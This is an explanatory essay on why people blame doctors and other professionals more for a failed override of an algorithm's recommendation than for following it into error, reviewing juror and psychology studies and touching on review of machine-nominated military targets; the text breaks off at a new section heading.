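# Blame for overriding an algorithm's recommendation, and what it means for contesting machine-nominated targets

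## Following, overriding and being blamed: what is compared

When a professional overrides a diagnostic program, risk score or similar tool and turns out to be wrong, observers often judge the error more harshly than if the same harm had resulted from following the tool's recommendation. Researchers have looked for this difference in judgments about doctors, auditors and judges, and have not always found it. The difference matters because hospitals, courts and armed forces rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes, and someone who expects extra blame for disagreeing with the machine has a reason to go along with it.

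Suppose two radiologists each read a brain scan and report no bleeding. Both scans show a bleed, treatment comes too late, and both patients suffer the same injury. The only difference is that one doctor's software flagged the bleed and the other's missed it. When Michael Bernstein and colleagues put cases much like these to mock jurors, nearly three quarters sided with the patient if the software had flagged the bleed, and half did if it had missed it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

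### Decision aids, and what it means to override one

A *decision aid* is any tool, from a paper scoring rule to an AI model, that gives a professional a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. This excludes systems that make the decision in practice while a person is nominally in charge. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a study of how laypeople react to harm from algorithms, gives the example of tenant-screening products that disqualify applicants without showing the property manager the details behind the result. The manager therefore has no basis for an independent decision.

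A *prediction* estimates how likely something is, and a *recommendation* advises what to do about it. The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that produces both to help call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible maltreatment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the tool in use. For most reports, the tool predicts the risk of later trouble, such as a child's removal from home, as a score from 1 to 20. When the removal risk reaches 18, the tool also strongly recommends an investigation by labelling the report "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who wants to drop the case needs a supervisor's approval.

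Only a recommendation can be overridden in any clear sense. A worker may fully believe a score of 15 and still decline to investigate, because the caller's account, recent investigations and the staff available also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly distinguish trusting such a tool from adhering to it. If the case later goes badly, a critic can accuse the worker of ignoring the score, but the accusation assumes someone had decided that a 15 called for action.

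A person *follows* an aid by deciding as it recommends and *overrides* it by deciding against its recommendation. Following covers two different situations, since a doctor may have reached the same view alone or may have thought otherwise and yielded.

Experimenters can tell agreeing from yielding if they record the person's opinion before showing the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on reliance on AI advice, uses two measures:

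- Agreement fraction: decisions that match the system's advice, divided by all decisions.
- Switch fraction: decisions that the person changed to match the system, divided by all cases of initial disagreement.

Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans, initially agrees with the software on 80, and switches to its answer on 5 of the other 20. Her agreement fraction is 85%, which looks like deference. But her switch fraction is only 25%, so she usually kept her own judgment when it differed from the software's. Similarly, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance only for cases where the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own judgment, as the probability that the final decision matches the recommendation.

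Most laboratory studies now collect the first opinion, as did 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). Ordinary records often contain only the software's output and the final decision, and an investigator then cannot tell whether Bell agreed with the software or gave in to it. *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo, 2006) applied this distinction to blame. Medical students and undergraduates read about a doctor who erred after agreeing with an aid, after following it against his own opinion, after defying it, or without an aid.

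### Shielding and penalty

For a patient who does have a bleed, the possible cases are these.

| Software | Radiologist | Relation to the aid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the bleed | Reports it | Follows, aid right | Correct decision |
| Flags the bleed | Misses it (Ames) | Overrides, aid right | Failed override |
| Misses the bleed | Reports it | Overrides, aid wrong | Successful override |
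| Misses the bleed | Misses it (Bell) | Follows, aid wrong | Error made by following |
| No software | Misses it | No aid to follow | Unaided error |

The last row supplies the point of comparison. The *unaided baseline* is the blame that a professional receives for the same error with no decision aid involved. With it, the difference between Ames and Bell divides into two parts:

- The *shielding effect* is the baseline minus the blame for an error made by following. It measures how far the aid protects someone who went along with it.
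- The *override penalty* is the blame for a failed override minus the baseline. It measures how much worse off someone is for having gone against the aid.

The *blame asymmetry* is the blame for a failed override minus the blame for an error made by following. It equals the shielding effect plus the override penalty, so very different combinations of the two can produce the same asymmetry. Here is an invented example, with blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

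| | Error made by following | Unaided error | Failed override | Shielding | Penalty | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside hospital | 40 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Westside hospital | 60 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

At Eastside, a doctor who overrides the software and errs gets 60 points of blame, the same as she would have got before the hospital bought it, and a doctor who follows it into an error gets fewer. At Westside, a doctor who follows the software into an error is blamed as much as she would have been without it, while one who overrides it and errs is blamed more.

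Once a recommendation is on the screen, the doctor can no longer decide without one, and at both hospitals she has the same incentive to follow it, worth 20 points of blame. The hospitals differ in whether a doctor would want the software at all. An Eastside doctor has good reason to welcome it, while a Westside doctor might prefer never to see its output. The remedies differ too. Westside could restore the old position by protecting doctors who override in good faith, but at Eastside those doctors are blamed no more than they were before the software. Real cases can mix the two parts, and either part can be negative. For example, if observers thought it was lazy to follow a machine into an error, a follower might get 70 points at either hospital, which is a shielding effect of minus 10.

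Both patterns have some support. Pezzo found that doctors who had agreed with or heeded the aid were faulted less, while those who had defied it were faulted at roughly the baseline level, which fits the Eastside pattern. Bernstein refers to an "AI penalty" in describing the mock-juror results, which fits the Westside pattern.

An experiment without an unaided group cannot separate a reduction in blame for following advice from an increase in blame for overriding it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had US adults judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a chemotherapy dose, with harm to the patient in every version. They measured the difference in judgments between the two choices, and they acknowledge that their design doesn't cover doctors who received no AI advice. They use "shielding effect" to mean that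 a doctor is judged more favorably than one who made the opposite choice, a difference that could come entirely from a penalty for overriding.

### A failed override means that the aid was right

A yes-or-no decision has only two options, so if a person errs, the aid's recommendation must have been right if the person overrode it and wrong if the person followed it. This complicates nearly every study of the subject.

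Ames differs from Bell in two ways. She disobeyed the software, and she had the correct answer in front of her, while the software misled Bell or at least gave him no help. If observers blame Ames more, they may be objecting to her disobedience, or they may think she wasted a better chance to avoid the error. People might well react the same way if a colleague had given the warning.

Tobia and colleagues state that the doctors in their scenarios who rejected the advice had rejected correct advice, and that those who accepted it had accepted advice that was wrong for the patient. The law may treat these two errors differently. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) writes that a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may be accused of misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be accused of disregarding available information.

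Even when measured against an unaided doctor, the override penalty combines blame for disobeying the algorithm with blame for ignoring a correct answer, because a doctor working alone does neither. The shielding effect is similarly mixed, because Bell's software gave him both something to obey and bad information.

A decision with more than two options can separate blame for disobeying the aid from blame for erring when the aid was right. Suppose the aid recommends treating a patient for pneumonia, the doctor overrides it and treats for heart failure, and the patient turns out to have a clot in the lung. The doctor disobeyed and erred, but the aid was wrong too. If observers blame this doctor no more than one who followed the aid and treated for pneumonia, then they are not blaming disobedience itself. Researchers can also ask observers for a judgment before revealing how the case ended,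 when observers cannot yet know who was right. This also removes *outcome bias*, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time.

A doctor deciding whether to override, though, faces both ingredients together. She knows that if she goes against a yes-or-no recommendation and errs, the record will show that the machine was right. Her *anticipated blame*, the blame she expects (which may be more or less than observers would actually give), covers both. The distinction between them matters more to someone asking whether the extra blame is fair.

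### Blame, liability, punishment and standing

Anyone can assign blame in the everyday sense, whether a patient, a colleague or a newspaper reader. *Blaming Humans and Machines* notes that blame has no agreed definition, and participants in that study applied their own understanding of the word. Participants in other experiments judge fault, responsibility or reasonableness, and a change in one of these judgments need not come with a change in the others.

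Courts decide legal liability. In both the United States and Germany, according to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, the patient must generally prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. In the United States, a lay jury typically decides between rival experts hired by the parties. German judges rely heavily on independent experts appointed by the court. The study's participants rated whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision, which bears only on breach. The scenario also presented the AI tool as the hospital's routine system, which gave it some *institutional authority*, the standing a system gains from being adopted by an organisation, regardless of its accuracy.

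A doctor can be wrong without being liable. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* distinguishes an understandable failure to see an abnormality from a negligent one. It adds that this is hard to explain to a jury, because the abnormality looks obvious once someone has pointed to it on the image.

Punishment is a penalty that someone imposes, such as a criminal court, an employer or a participant in an experiment. It does not always track judgments of responsibility. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants shifted slightly more responsibility from a decision-maker to the adviser when the adviser was a human than when it was an AI, but they did not punish the decision-maker any less for following the human. Measuring only responsibility would therefore have given the false impression that participants punished the two cases differently.

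Regulators, employers and peers decide whether a professional loses standing, and this can happen without a lawsuit. In England, NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the health service, and the General Medical Council oversees doctors' fitness to practise. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Daniel Sokol says that NHS Resolution has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor and that the Council has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI.

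All of these depend on somebody noticing the error, and some errors stay hidden. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give the example of a judge jailing a defendant who would not have committed a crime if released. Nobody observes what that defendant would have done, so the judge may face no scrutiny.

### Trusting the aid too much or too little

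The blame asymmetry is easy to confuse with two better-known findings about how people use machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes *automation bias* as the tendency to "overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". This bias produces errors of omission, when a person overlooks a problem the system failed to flag, and errors of commission, when a person acts on a wrong recommendation. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to resist relying on an algorithm even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgment. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) pairs it with *algorithm appreciation*, a greater readiness to take identical advice from an algorithm than from a person. Whether people show aversion or appreciation depends on the task. According to MIT Sloan's summary, a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies found that people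 preferred AI where they considered it more capable than humans and the task needed no personal tailoring.

These tendencies concern what a person believes about the aid, whereas the asymmetry concerns how other people treat that person afterwards. A doctor who is sure the software is wrong but follows it to stay out of trouble does not have automation bias, though from outside she looks like a doctor who does. Automation bias can also appear where blame plays little part. Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The readings had no clinical consequences, so fear of blame is unlikely to explain the drop.

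Working radiologists also report complacency and legal concern separately. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 users of a brain-bleed tool, found that 4 agreed they scrutinised a scan less thoroughly after a negative AI result, while 21 reported concern about their legal position when overriding the tool. The sample is small, and the figure of 4 is probably too low because people are poor judges of their own complacency. Better knowledge of the tool's accuracy would not necessarily remove the legal concern.

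A military decision aid may produce a *target nomination*, a proposal that the armed forces consider attacking a person or object, subject to human review. A reviewer can err by following the aid and approving an invalid target, a *wrongful strike*, or by overriding it and rejecting a valid one, a *missed target*. Unlike the two missed bleeds, these errors do different kinds of harm to different people.

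## Why a failed override attracts more blame, and whether it deserves to

Most explanations for the blame asymmetry come from psychology studies of car crashes, robberies and heart operations, which involved no decision aids. A third radiologist, Cole, helps in applying them. Ames overrode correct software and Bell followed mistaken software, but Cole missed the same bleed with no software, so Cole's blame is the unaided baseline.

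### Norm theory

After an accident, people think about how it might not have happened. In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) argued that people construct these alternatives after the event, and that some features of an event are easier to imagine differently than others. An exception is easy to change because people can replace it with what normally happens. A bad outcome then feels worse if what normally happens would have avoided it.

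One of the experiments they describe concerns a Mr Jones, who dies when a truck runs a red light and hits his car. In one version, he left work at the usual time but drove home by an unusual route. In the other, he left early and took his usual route. Participants completed a thought his family might have had, beginning "If only". More than 80% of the answers that mentioned the time or the route changed whichever had been unusual back to normal.

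In a department where radiologists nearly always follow the software, an override is unusual. When Ames's patient comes to harm, observers can easily think "if only she had followed the software." To undo Bell's error, they have to imagine him doing something unusual, rejecting a reassuring result. Norm theory therefore predicts an override penalty. It predicts little shielding, because reading a scan unaided is as ordinary for Cole as following the software is for Bell. In a department where staff dismissed most of the software's alerts, following one would be unusual, and the penalty should shrink or reverse.

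The effect of exceptions on regret is well supported. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) replicated it in two preregistered studies with 684 participants. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) extended the idea to AI and found that going against the prevailing norm amplified regret. It made no significant difference whether the norm in favour of AI came from colleagues or superiors.

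The person who feels more regret may not be the one who gets more blame, however, as an example from Kahneman and Miller shows. Mr Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers and Mr Smith often does. Each gives a ride to a man who robs him. Of 138 people, 88% expected Jones to feel more regret, but 77% expected others to criticise Smith more, presumably because his habit seemed more imprudent. By analogy, a doctor who overrides an algorithm once in her career and errs may feel terrible about it, but her colleagues may be harsher on someone who overrides it every week.

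So norm theory is better evidence about what Ames will feel than about what others will think of her. Outsiders do sometimes judge exceptions differently. In a study by Miller and McFarland that the same paper reports, participants recommended over $100,000 more compensation for a man injured in a robbery if it happened in a shop he didn't normally use. But they were asked how much the victim should receive, not whether he was to blame.

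### Outcome bias

A sensible decision can turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether the result changes how people judge the decision. They gave 20 undergraduates a set of medical decisions, including one about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were the same in both versions. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias in their own ratings.

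*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. Unlike the students, few participants rejected the use of outcomes in principle. Only 44 said that the outcome should not count, so many people may not regard judging a decision by its outcome as a mistake. The effect also appears in professional settings. *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors’ evaluations* (Jordan Lowe and Reckers, 2006) reviewed studies of legal cases against auditors and described the effect as robust.

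But outcome bias alone explains neither shielding nor a penalty. Ames, Bell and Cole all end up with the same injured patient. If the injury adds 30 points to each doctor's blame, the differences in blame between them stay the same. Outcome bias can produce an asymmetry only if the bad outcome adds more blame for Ames than for the others.

One possible reason is that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against a decision, as Baron and Hershey suggested. Ames had one of those arguments on the screen in front of her, while Bell may have had only a faint shadow on the scan. The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. When participants rated the importance of different considerations, the outcome shifted their ratings for physicians' decisions to operate, but not for patients' decisions or for decisions about testing.

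People can also judge a choice more harshly when they learn that the rejected alternative would have turned out better. In another of the experiments, a man takes a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300, though he got $200 either way. Bell also rejected an option that would have been better, but perhaps nobody had proposed it to him.

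Failure can also make a decision look less normal than it did beforehand, which connects outcome bias with norm theory. Aiyer and colleagues asked whether most people in the situation would have chosen the operation. Agreement averaged 4.04 out of 5 after a success and 3.78 after a failure. In Lipshitz and Barak (1995), *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, Israeli officers likewise thought that a military decision fitted the norms less well if it had failed. Failure also affected their judgments more than success did. Lipshitz and Barak expected outcomes to matter most where norms conflicted, as they do for someone torn between a recommendation and her own judgment, but found this only when they asked the officers what they would do themselves after seeing a colleague's result.

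*Either a medal or a corporal* (Lipshitz, 1989) is probably the closest of these studies to a failed override. Israeli officers judged a decision-maker who either obeyed his orders or disobeyed them to do what the situation called for, and who either succeeded or failed. They considered the successful decisions more justified and better reasoned, even though only the outcome differed. How much they rewarded or punished him depended on the combination of the outcome and what they expected of someone in his role. The parallel is loose, because an order binds a person in a way that a recommendation does not.

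### Control and excuses

People also excuse someone who had little control over what happened. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) divides control into three parts: whether the person acted freely, whether the action caused the harm, and whether the person wanted or foresaw the harm. Constraints on any of these can reduce blame. Alicke contrasts this account with models in which an observer works through a sequence of questions. In the psychologist Shaver's model, the observer decides who caused the harm, then whether that person acted knowingly and voluntarily, and assigns blame only after ruling out acceptable excuses and justifications.

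On either view, Ames is more open to blame. She acted freely, and the software had flagged what she missed, so she had more reason than Cole to foresee the harm. Bell had less reason than Cole to foresee it, and unlike Cole, he can also justify his decision by saying he relied on the tool the hospital gave him. This account predicts both an override penalty and a shielding effect.

Alicke adds that observers don't assess control neutrally. They react to the person and the event, often before going through the evidence, and then interpret the evidence to support the blame they already feel. *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) describes an earlier experiment that shows this. A man named John drives home at about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone, hurrying to hide either an anniversary present or a vial of cocaine from his parents, and hits another car. In every version something else also contributes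 to the crash: spilled oil, a branch covering a stop sign, or another driver who ignores one. Asked for the primary cause, 43 of 87 students named John when he was hiding the present and 69 of 87 when he was hiding the cocaine, although he drove at the same speed in both cases.

An observer who thinks Ames arrogant for defying the software may likewise exaggerate how clear the warning was. Alicke also found that participants held John much less responsible when another driver had been negligent (4.1 out of 10) than when an obstacle was involved, either oil (7.8) or a branch (7.7). Mistaken software may therefore protect Bell from blame if observers treat it more like the negligent driver than like the oil.

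### Sharing blame with a machine

The evidence on that question is mixed. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. If this carries over to machines that only give advice, Bell would get less blame because the software made a bad mistake, while Ames would get no such reduction because the software was right.

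*Blaming Humans and Machines* found more variation between people. Participants who thought machines were unsuitable targets of blame did not blame them, while the rest blamed them about as much as they blamed anyone else. Across the three studies, which had a total of 1,153 participants, people also blamed both the developers and the users heavily, so blaming the developer need not mean excusing the doctor. However, the AI made the decisions in these scenarios, whereas Bell made the final decision in his.

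In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, slightly more responsibility shifted to human advisers than to AI advisers, but only when the decision-maker had followed the advice. When the decision-maker had defied advice to behave well, the source of the advice made no detectable difference. If people judge professional errors the same way, Ames would be blamed no less for ignoring a machine than for ignoring a colleague.

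People may judge themselves differently from how observers judge them. Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, asked people to imagine giving up the phone they had planned to buy because a shop assistant or an algorithm-based website recommended another, which then disappointed them. When imagining the situation a year later, participants rated their own responsibility at 8.1 out of 10 after the assistant's advice and 6.4 after the website's. Regret and guilt did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence, because the analysis included only 38 people and the difference in responsibility was not significant when they imagined the time just after the purchase. If the finding is right, though, someone in Bell's position may expect observers to blame him less for following the software than they will.

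### Following as giving up one's judgment

An observer might instead think that Bell let the software do his job, as people sometimes think of judges who rely on risk scores. That view adds to Bell's blame for following the recommendation. Nobody can make the same complaint about Cole, so the shielding effect shrinks, and it turns negative if the complaint outweighs Bell's excuse.

How Bell came to follow the software should matter. If he studied the scan, saw nothing and found that the software agreed, he did not give up his own judgment. If he suspected a bleed but dropped the idea when the software found none, he abandoned the right answer. If he never looked, the complaint is true. In Pezzo's scenarios, doctors who had yielded to an aid against their own opinion still received less blame than unaided doctors, so the excuse seems to have had the stronger effect there. *Would I regret being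 different?* gives some support to the other side, since people regretted relying on AI more than relying on human advice.

These are the predictions of the different accounts, for a workplace where following is normal.

| Account | Shielding effect | Override penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Norm theory | Little or none | Yes |
| Outcome bias alone | None | None |
| Outcome bias that makes the ignored warning more noticeable | Little or none | Yes |
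| Control and excuses | Yes | Yes |
| Following as giving up judgment | Negative | None |

Pezzo's overall result, a shielding effect with roughly no penalty, is hard to reconcile with norm theory but fits the idea that a follower has an excuse. A penalty, such as the one Bernstein reports among mock jurors, could come from norm theory, from the noticeable warning, or from the doctor having more reason to foresee the harm. An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by telling observers how often the doctor's colleagues override, which should change the penalty if norm theory is right but leaves the warning unchanged.

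### The case that Ames deserves it

None of this psychology settles whether the harsher judgment is wrong. There is a reasonable argument that it is right:

1. A reliable aid's recommendation is evidence about the correct answer.
2. A careful person gives evidence its due weight.
3. Someone who overrode a reliable aid and turned out to be wrong probably did not do so.

If all of that holds, people who blame Ames more are responding sensibly to a sign of carelessness.

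A reliable aid provides evidence, but the amount varies. Software with good overall accuracy can be inaccurate for unusual patients. It may also add little to what the doctor already knows. If Ames had already noticed and considered the grey patch that triggered the flag, the flag gave her less new information than the accuracy figure suggests.

Giving evidence its due weight can also mean rejecting the recommendation. Take a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely at the outset, and a doctor whose errors are unrelated to the aid's. If the aid is right 95% of the time, its recommendation favours one answer by 19 to 1. An override is then more likely to be right than wrong only if the doctor's own evidence favours the opposite answer by more than 19 to 1. If the aid is right 60% of the time, she needs only 1.5 to 1. A careful doctor should rarely override the better aid, but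 she may have examined the patient or read an old scan that the software never received, and sometimes that will be enough. (Researchers studying auditors have measured how far observers' blame actually follows an aid's reliability.)

The weakest step is inferring carelessness from the failure. A radiologist might read 1,000 scans in a year with software that is right on 900 of them. She overrides it 100 times, when her own evidence is strong, and each override has a 70% chance of being right. These are her expected results for the year:

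| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows (900 scans) | 870 correct | 30 errors |
| She overrides (100 scans) | 30 errors | 70 correct |

If a missed bleed and a false alarm are equally bad, all 100 overrides were justified, because following the algorithm would have had only a 30% chance of being right each time. If she had never overridden it, she would have made 100 errors instead of 60.

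But 30 of the overrides failed. A hospital that reviews overrides only after a patient is harmed will never look at the 70 that succeeded, so in every case it examines, the software was right and the doctor was wrong. A reviewer might also cite the software's 90% accuracy, but that figure is irrelevant here because the software was only 30% accurate on the scans where she disagreed with it.

The assumption that both errors are equally bad matters a good deal. If missing a bleed is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, a doctor should dismiss a flag only when she is more than 90% sure that there is no bleed. A 70% chance of being right would not justify what Ames did, though it would amply justify an override in the other direction, where the doctor reports a bleed that the software missed.

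Failure is still some evidence of carelessness. Suppose that careful doctors are right in 70% of their overrides and careless ones in 40%. If each group makes 100 overrides, the careful doctors have 30 failures and the careless ones 60. A reviewer who picks a failure at random has a two-in-three chance of finding a careless doctor, compared with one in two for an override picked at random. But if careful doctors make 80 of every 100 overrides, they account for 24 of the 36 failures, and a reviewer who assumes carelessness will be wrong two times out of three.

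The same reasoning applies to Bell, so it is hard to use it to justify a difference in blame. Suppose two equally large groups of doctors use software that is wrong on 100 of every 1,000 scans. Careless doctors accept every recommendation, so each makes 100 errors by following the software. Careful doctors catch half of its mistakes, so each makes 50. Two thirds of the errors made by following then come from careless doctors, the same share as for failed overrides when the groups are equally large. With these numbers, a reviewer who infers carelessness from Ames's failure should infer it equally from Bell's.

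A hospital that keeps a doctor in the process wants her to disagree with the software sometimes, and some of her overrides will fail. If the hospital blames her more for a failed override than for an error she made by following the software, it penalises her for doing the part of the job that the software can't do. This doesn't excuse an override made on a whim, since her role is to disagree when she has grounds to.

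### When a harsher judgment is fair

Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. If reviewers don't know what Ames knew, the outcome is a legitimate clue to it, because bad outcomes are somewhat more common after bad reasoning. Reviewers who know everything she knew learn nothing more from the outcome about how well she decided.

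A harsher judgment is therefore fairest when the aid was highly reliable on that kind of case, the doctor knew this or should have, and she gave no reason for overriding it. Unlike Bell, she had the right answer in front of her and could have avoided the error by looking again. A poor reason, such as one the software had already taken into account, is little better than none. Not giving a reason should count less against her if the hospital's system never asks for one.

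Reviewers are biased if they know the odds and a doctor's reasons for an override, and still think worse of her than they would if the same override had succeeded. A hospital could check for this by asking doctors to record their reasons at the time and giving reviewers a random sample of overrides with the outcomes removed. The sample would include successful overrides, some of which will also turn out to have been careless.

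## Doctors judged after going against a decision aid

Observers usually judge doctors more harshly for an error made by overriding a decision aid than for the same error made by following one. The experiments agree less on whether this is because following the aid reduces blame or because overriding it adds blame, and only three of them include a doctor without an aid for comparison.

### Shielding or penalty

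In the smaller of Pezzo's two experiments, 59 undergraduates read about a doctor who made a right or wrong diagnosis, with or without a computer aid. They judged a wrong diagnosis less harshly if the doctor had used the aid, but they also gave less credit for a right one. In the larger experiment, 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates rated the doctor's fault. They rated the doctor less at fault for following the aid, but not more at fault for overriding it. The medical students were more lenient than the undergraduates, but when Pezzo asked them to answer as a layperson would, they predicted the undergraduates' judgments accurately.

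Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006) ran the most lifelike test, described in *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* They sent a DVD of a realistic malpractice trial to 1,000 adults eligible for jury service, and 655 returned usable answers. The doctor on trial had to decide whether to operate on a patient with possible appendicitis. In half of the eight versions, he used the Alvarado Score, a checklist that turns the patient's symptoms and test results into a number. The patient's symptoms were worth either 4 points, too few to suggest appendicitis, or 7, which makes it probable. The doctor did either what the symptoms called for or the opposite, and the patient suffered the same harm in every version.

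This design separates blame for defying the aid from blame for ignoring good evidence, which most of the other experiments do not do. A doctor who sends home a patient with strong symptoms has ignored good evidence whether or not he used the checklist. Some versions showed a doctor doing this without the checklist, so any extra blame for the doctor who had used it must come from defying the aid.

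Arkes and colleagues reported in a 2006 conference abstract that jurors were significantly more likely to rule against a doctor who used the checklist, got a high score and ignored it. In their journal article, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) reported that using the aid had no influence on the verdict, and that jurors cared whether the decision matched the symptoms. These findings could both be true, because an effect that appears in only one combination of conditions can vanish when all the aided doctors are compared with all the unaided ones. But the researchers concluded in the article that an aid doesn't change the likelihood of losing, so the trial is weak evidence that jurors penalize doctors for overriding one.

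The two accounts agree about punishment. The 249 jurors who ruled against the doctor rated how much punishment he deserved on a 10-point scale, and they were harsher if he had defied the checklist. Arkes and colleagues attributed this to harsh treatment of the defiant doctors, which makes it a penalty for defiance. However, these jurors were not a random selection. If those who ruled against the doctor in one version of the trial were more severe people than those who did so in another, their punishments would differ for that reason too.

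Nearly twenty years later, Bernstein and colleagues found a penalty in the verdicts themselves. Their study, which appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025, is the source of the two missed brain bleeds with which this subject began. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results in full. One group of 652 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another group of 682 judged one who had missed a cancer. Each person read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. These are the shares who sided with the patient:

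| What the participants read | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Without the error rates, the override penalty is 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. The shielding effect is only 6.3 points for the bleed, which could easily be due to chance, and 1.7 for the cancer. So the study shows a penalty but no clear shielding, the reverse of Pezzo's result.

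The two studies' results on shielding conflict less than they seem to. About 130 people read each version of the bleed case, so the margin of error on the 6.3-point difference is about 12 points either way. Bell's software might protect him by as much as 18 points, or even harm him slightly. The results on the penalty are harder to reconcile.

One possible reason is that the aids differed in how much new information they provided. Arkes's jurors could see that the patient had strong symptoms even when the doctor had no checklist, so the score added little. In the radiology cases, the flag was a warning that Cole never had. Another possible reason is that people's ideas about computers have changed. Bernstein suggested to Brown University that people often think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and few jurors would have thought that of a diagnostic program in 2006. Norm theory also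 predicts a smaller penalty at a time when few doctors used such programs. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

### Telling jurors how often the software is wrong

Some of Bernstein's participants were told one of the software's error rates. If they had read that the software also missed the abnormality, they were told its *false omission rate*, the share of its all-clears that are wrong, which was 1%. If they had read that it found the abnormality, they were told its *false discovery rate*, the share of its flags that are wrong, which was 50%.

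One program can easily have both rates. Suppose it reads 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a bleed. It flags 82 scans, of which 41 have a bleed, and clears the other 918, missing 9 bleeds. Half of its flags are false, and about 1% of its all-clears are wrong. It is also right about 950 of the 1,000 scans, so the patient's lawyer could truthfully call it 95% accurate, while the radiologist's lawyer could truthfully say that half of its flags are false.

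For the missed bleed, disclosing the false discovery rate lowered the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%, which was not significantly different from the share with no AI, so the information removed the penalty in that case. Disclosing the false omission rate also helped the other radiologist, lowering the share from 50% to 34%. Both effects were smaller for the missed cancer, which the researchers thought might reflect how severe participants considered the two conditions and their outcomes.

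Bernstein and colleagues suggest that mentioning the AI's errors gets people used to the idea of imperfection, and so makes them more forgiving of a radiologist's errors. A simpler explanation is that the error rates make the radiologist's mistake look more understandable. If half of all flags are false, a flag is weak evidence of a bleed. An all-clear is strong evidence against one when 99% of all-clears are correct, and a bleed that such good software missed was probably hard to see.

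These explanations lead to opposite predictions about software with few false alarms. Telling jurors that only 5% of its flags were wrong should still help the radiologist if any reminder of imperfection makes jurors forgiving. If jurors are weighing the evidence, it should hurt the radiologist, who dismissed a warning that was very likely to be right. The experiment used only rates that favoured the radiologist, so it can't show which explanation is right, and a hospital with excellent software shouldn't count on disclosure to protect its doctors.

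Disclosure also left much of the asymmetry in place, because it reduced blame for following the aid as well as for overriding it. The gap between the two narrowed from 22.9 points to 14.8 for the bleed and was practically unchanged for the cancer, going from 15.2 to 16.7. A radiologist who knew that a jury would hear the relevant error rate could expect less blame for any mistake, but still less for following the aid than for overriding it.

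Jurors who aren't told the software's error rates may see it very differently from the people who use it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 12 of 65 radiologists agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and only 2 agreed that they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression. A doctor who ignored what a juror considers a clear warning may have often seen similar alerts turn out to be wrong.

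### Reading the scan before seeing the software's answer

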